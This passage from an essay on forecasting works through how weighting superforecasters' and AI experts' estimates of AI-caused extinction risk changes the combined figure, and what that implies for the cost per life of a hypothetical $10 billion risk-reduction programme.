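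| Weight on AI experts | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| 0.2 | 0.90% | 0.58% |
| 0.4 | 1.43% | 0.87% |
| 0.5 | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 0.6 | 1.95% | 1.32% |
| 0.8 | 2.48% | 1.99% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% |

A better forecasting record would change the result substantially only if it reflected a very large advantage in accuracy. Suppose the superforecasters' squared errors, measured on the logarithm of the odds, were 30% smaller than the experts', and that this advantage lasted until 2100. If the two groups' errors are independent, the standard rule weights each group by one divided by its squared error, which gives the superforecasters 59% and the experts 41%. The geometric mean would fall from 1.07% to 0.89%. The superforecasters' squared errors would have to be less than a sixth of the experts' to bring it down to 0.5%. A lead that large is possible, since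 luck can make a large lead in skill look modest, but nobody has shown one over specialists, even on short-range questions.

Extremizing would change the estimate far more than any reasonable choice of weights. Squaring the odds, as in the earlier example, would turn 1.07% into about 0.01%. Extremizing can improve forecasts of political events over a few months, but nobody can check whether it improves forecasts of extinction.

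Moving all the weight from one group to the other changes the estimate by a factor of eight, which is smaller than the disagreement within each group. Even leaving out the two lowest estimates from the AI experts, two experts picked at random would typically differ by a factor of about ten. The superforecasters' estimates covered an even wider range. So choosing which members of a group to listen to can matter more than choosing between the groups. Any weighting of the two medians also gives an answer between 0.38% and 3%, although many participants in both groups gave estimates outside that range.

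Some decisions don't depend on any of this. Imagine a $10 billion programme that would cut the risk of AI extinction by a hundredth of its value, for example from 3% to 2.97%. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, it would cost this much for each life it could be expected to save:

| Estimate | Cost per life |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | $33,000 |
| Geometric mean, 1.07% | $12,000 |
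| Simple average, 1.69% | $7,400 |
| AI experts, 3% | $4,200 |

A government willing to pay $1 million to save a life should fund the programme on any of these estimates. A charity that could save a life elsewhere for $10,000 should fund it on the experts' estimate or the simple average, but not on the superforecasters' estimate or the geometric mean. The charity's decision would depend on how it combined the estimates, even if it trusted both groups equally.
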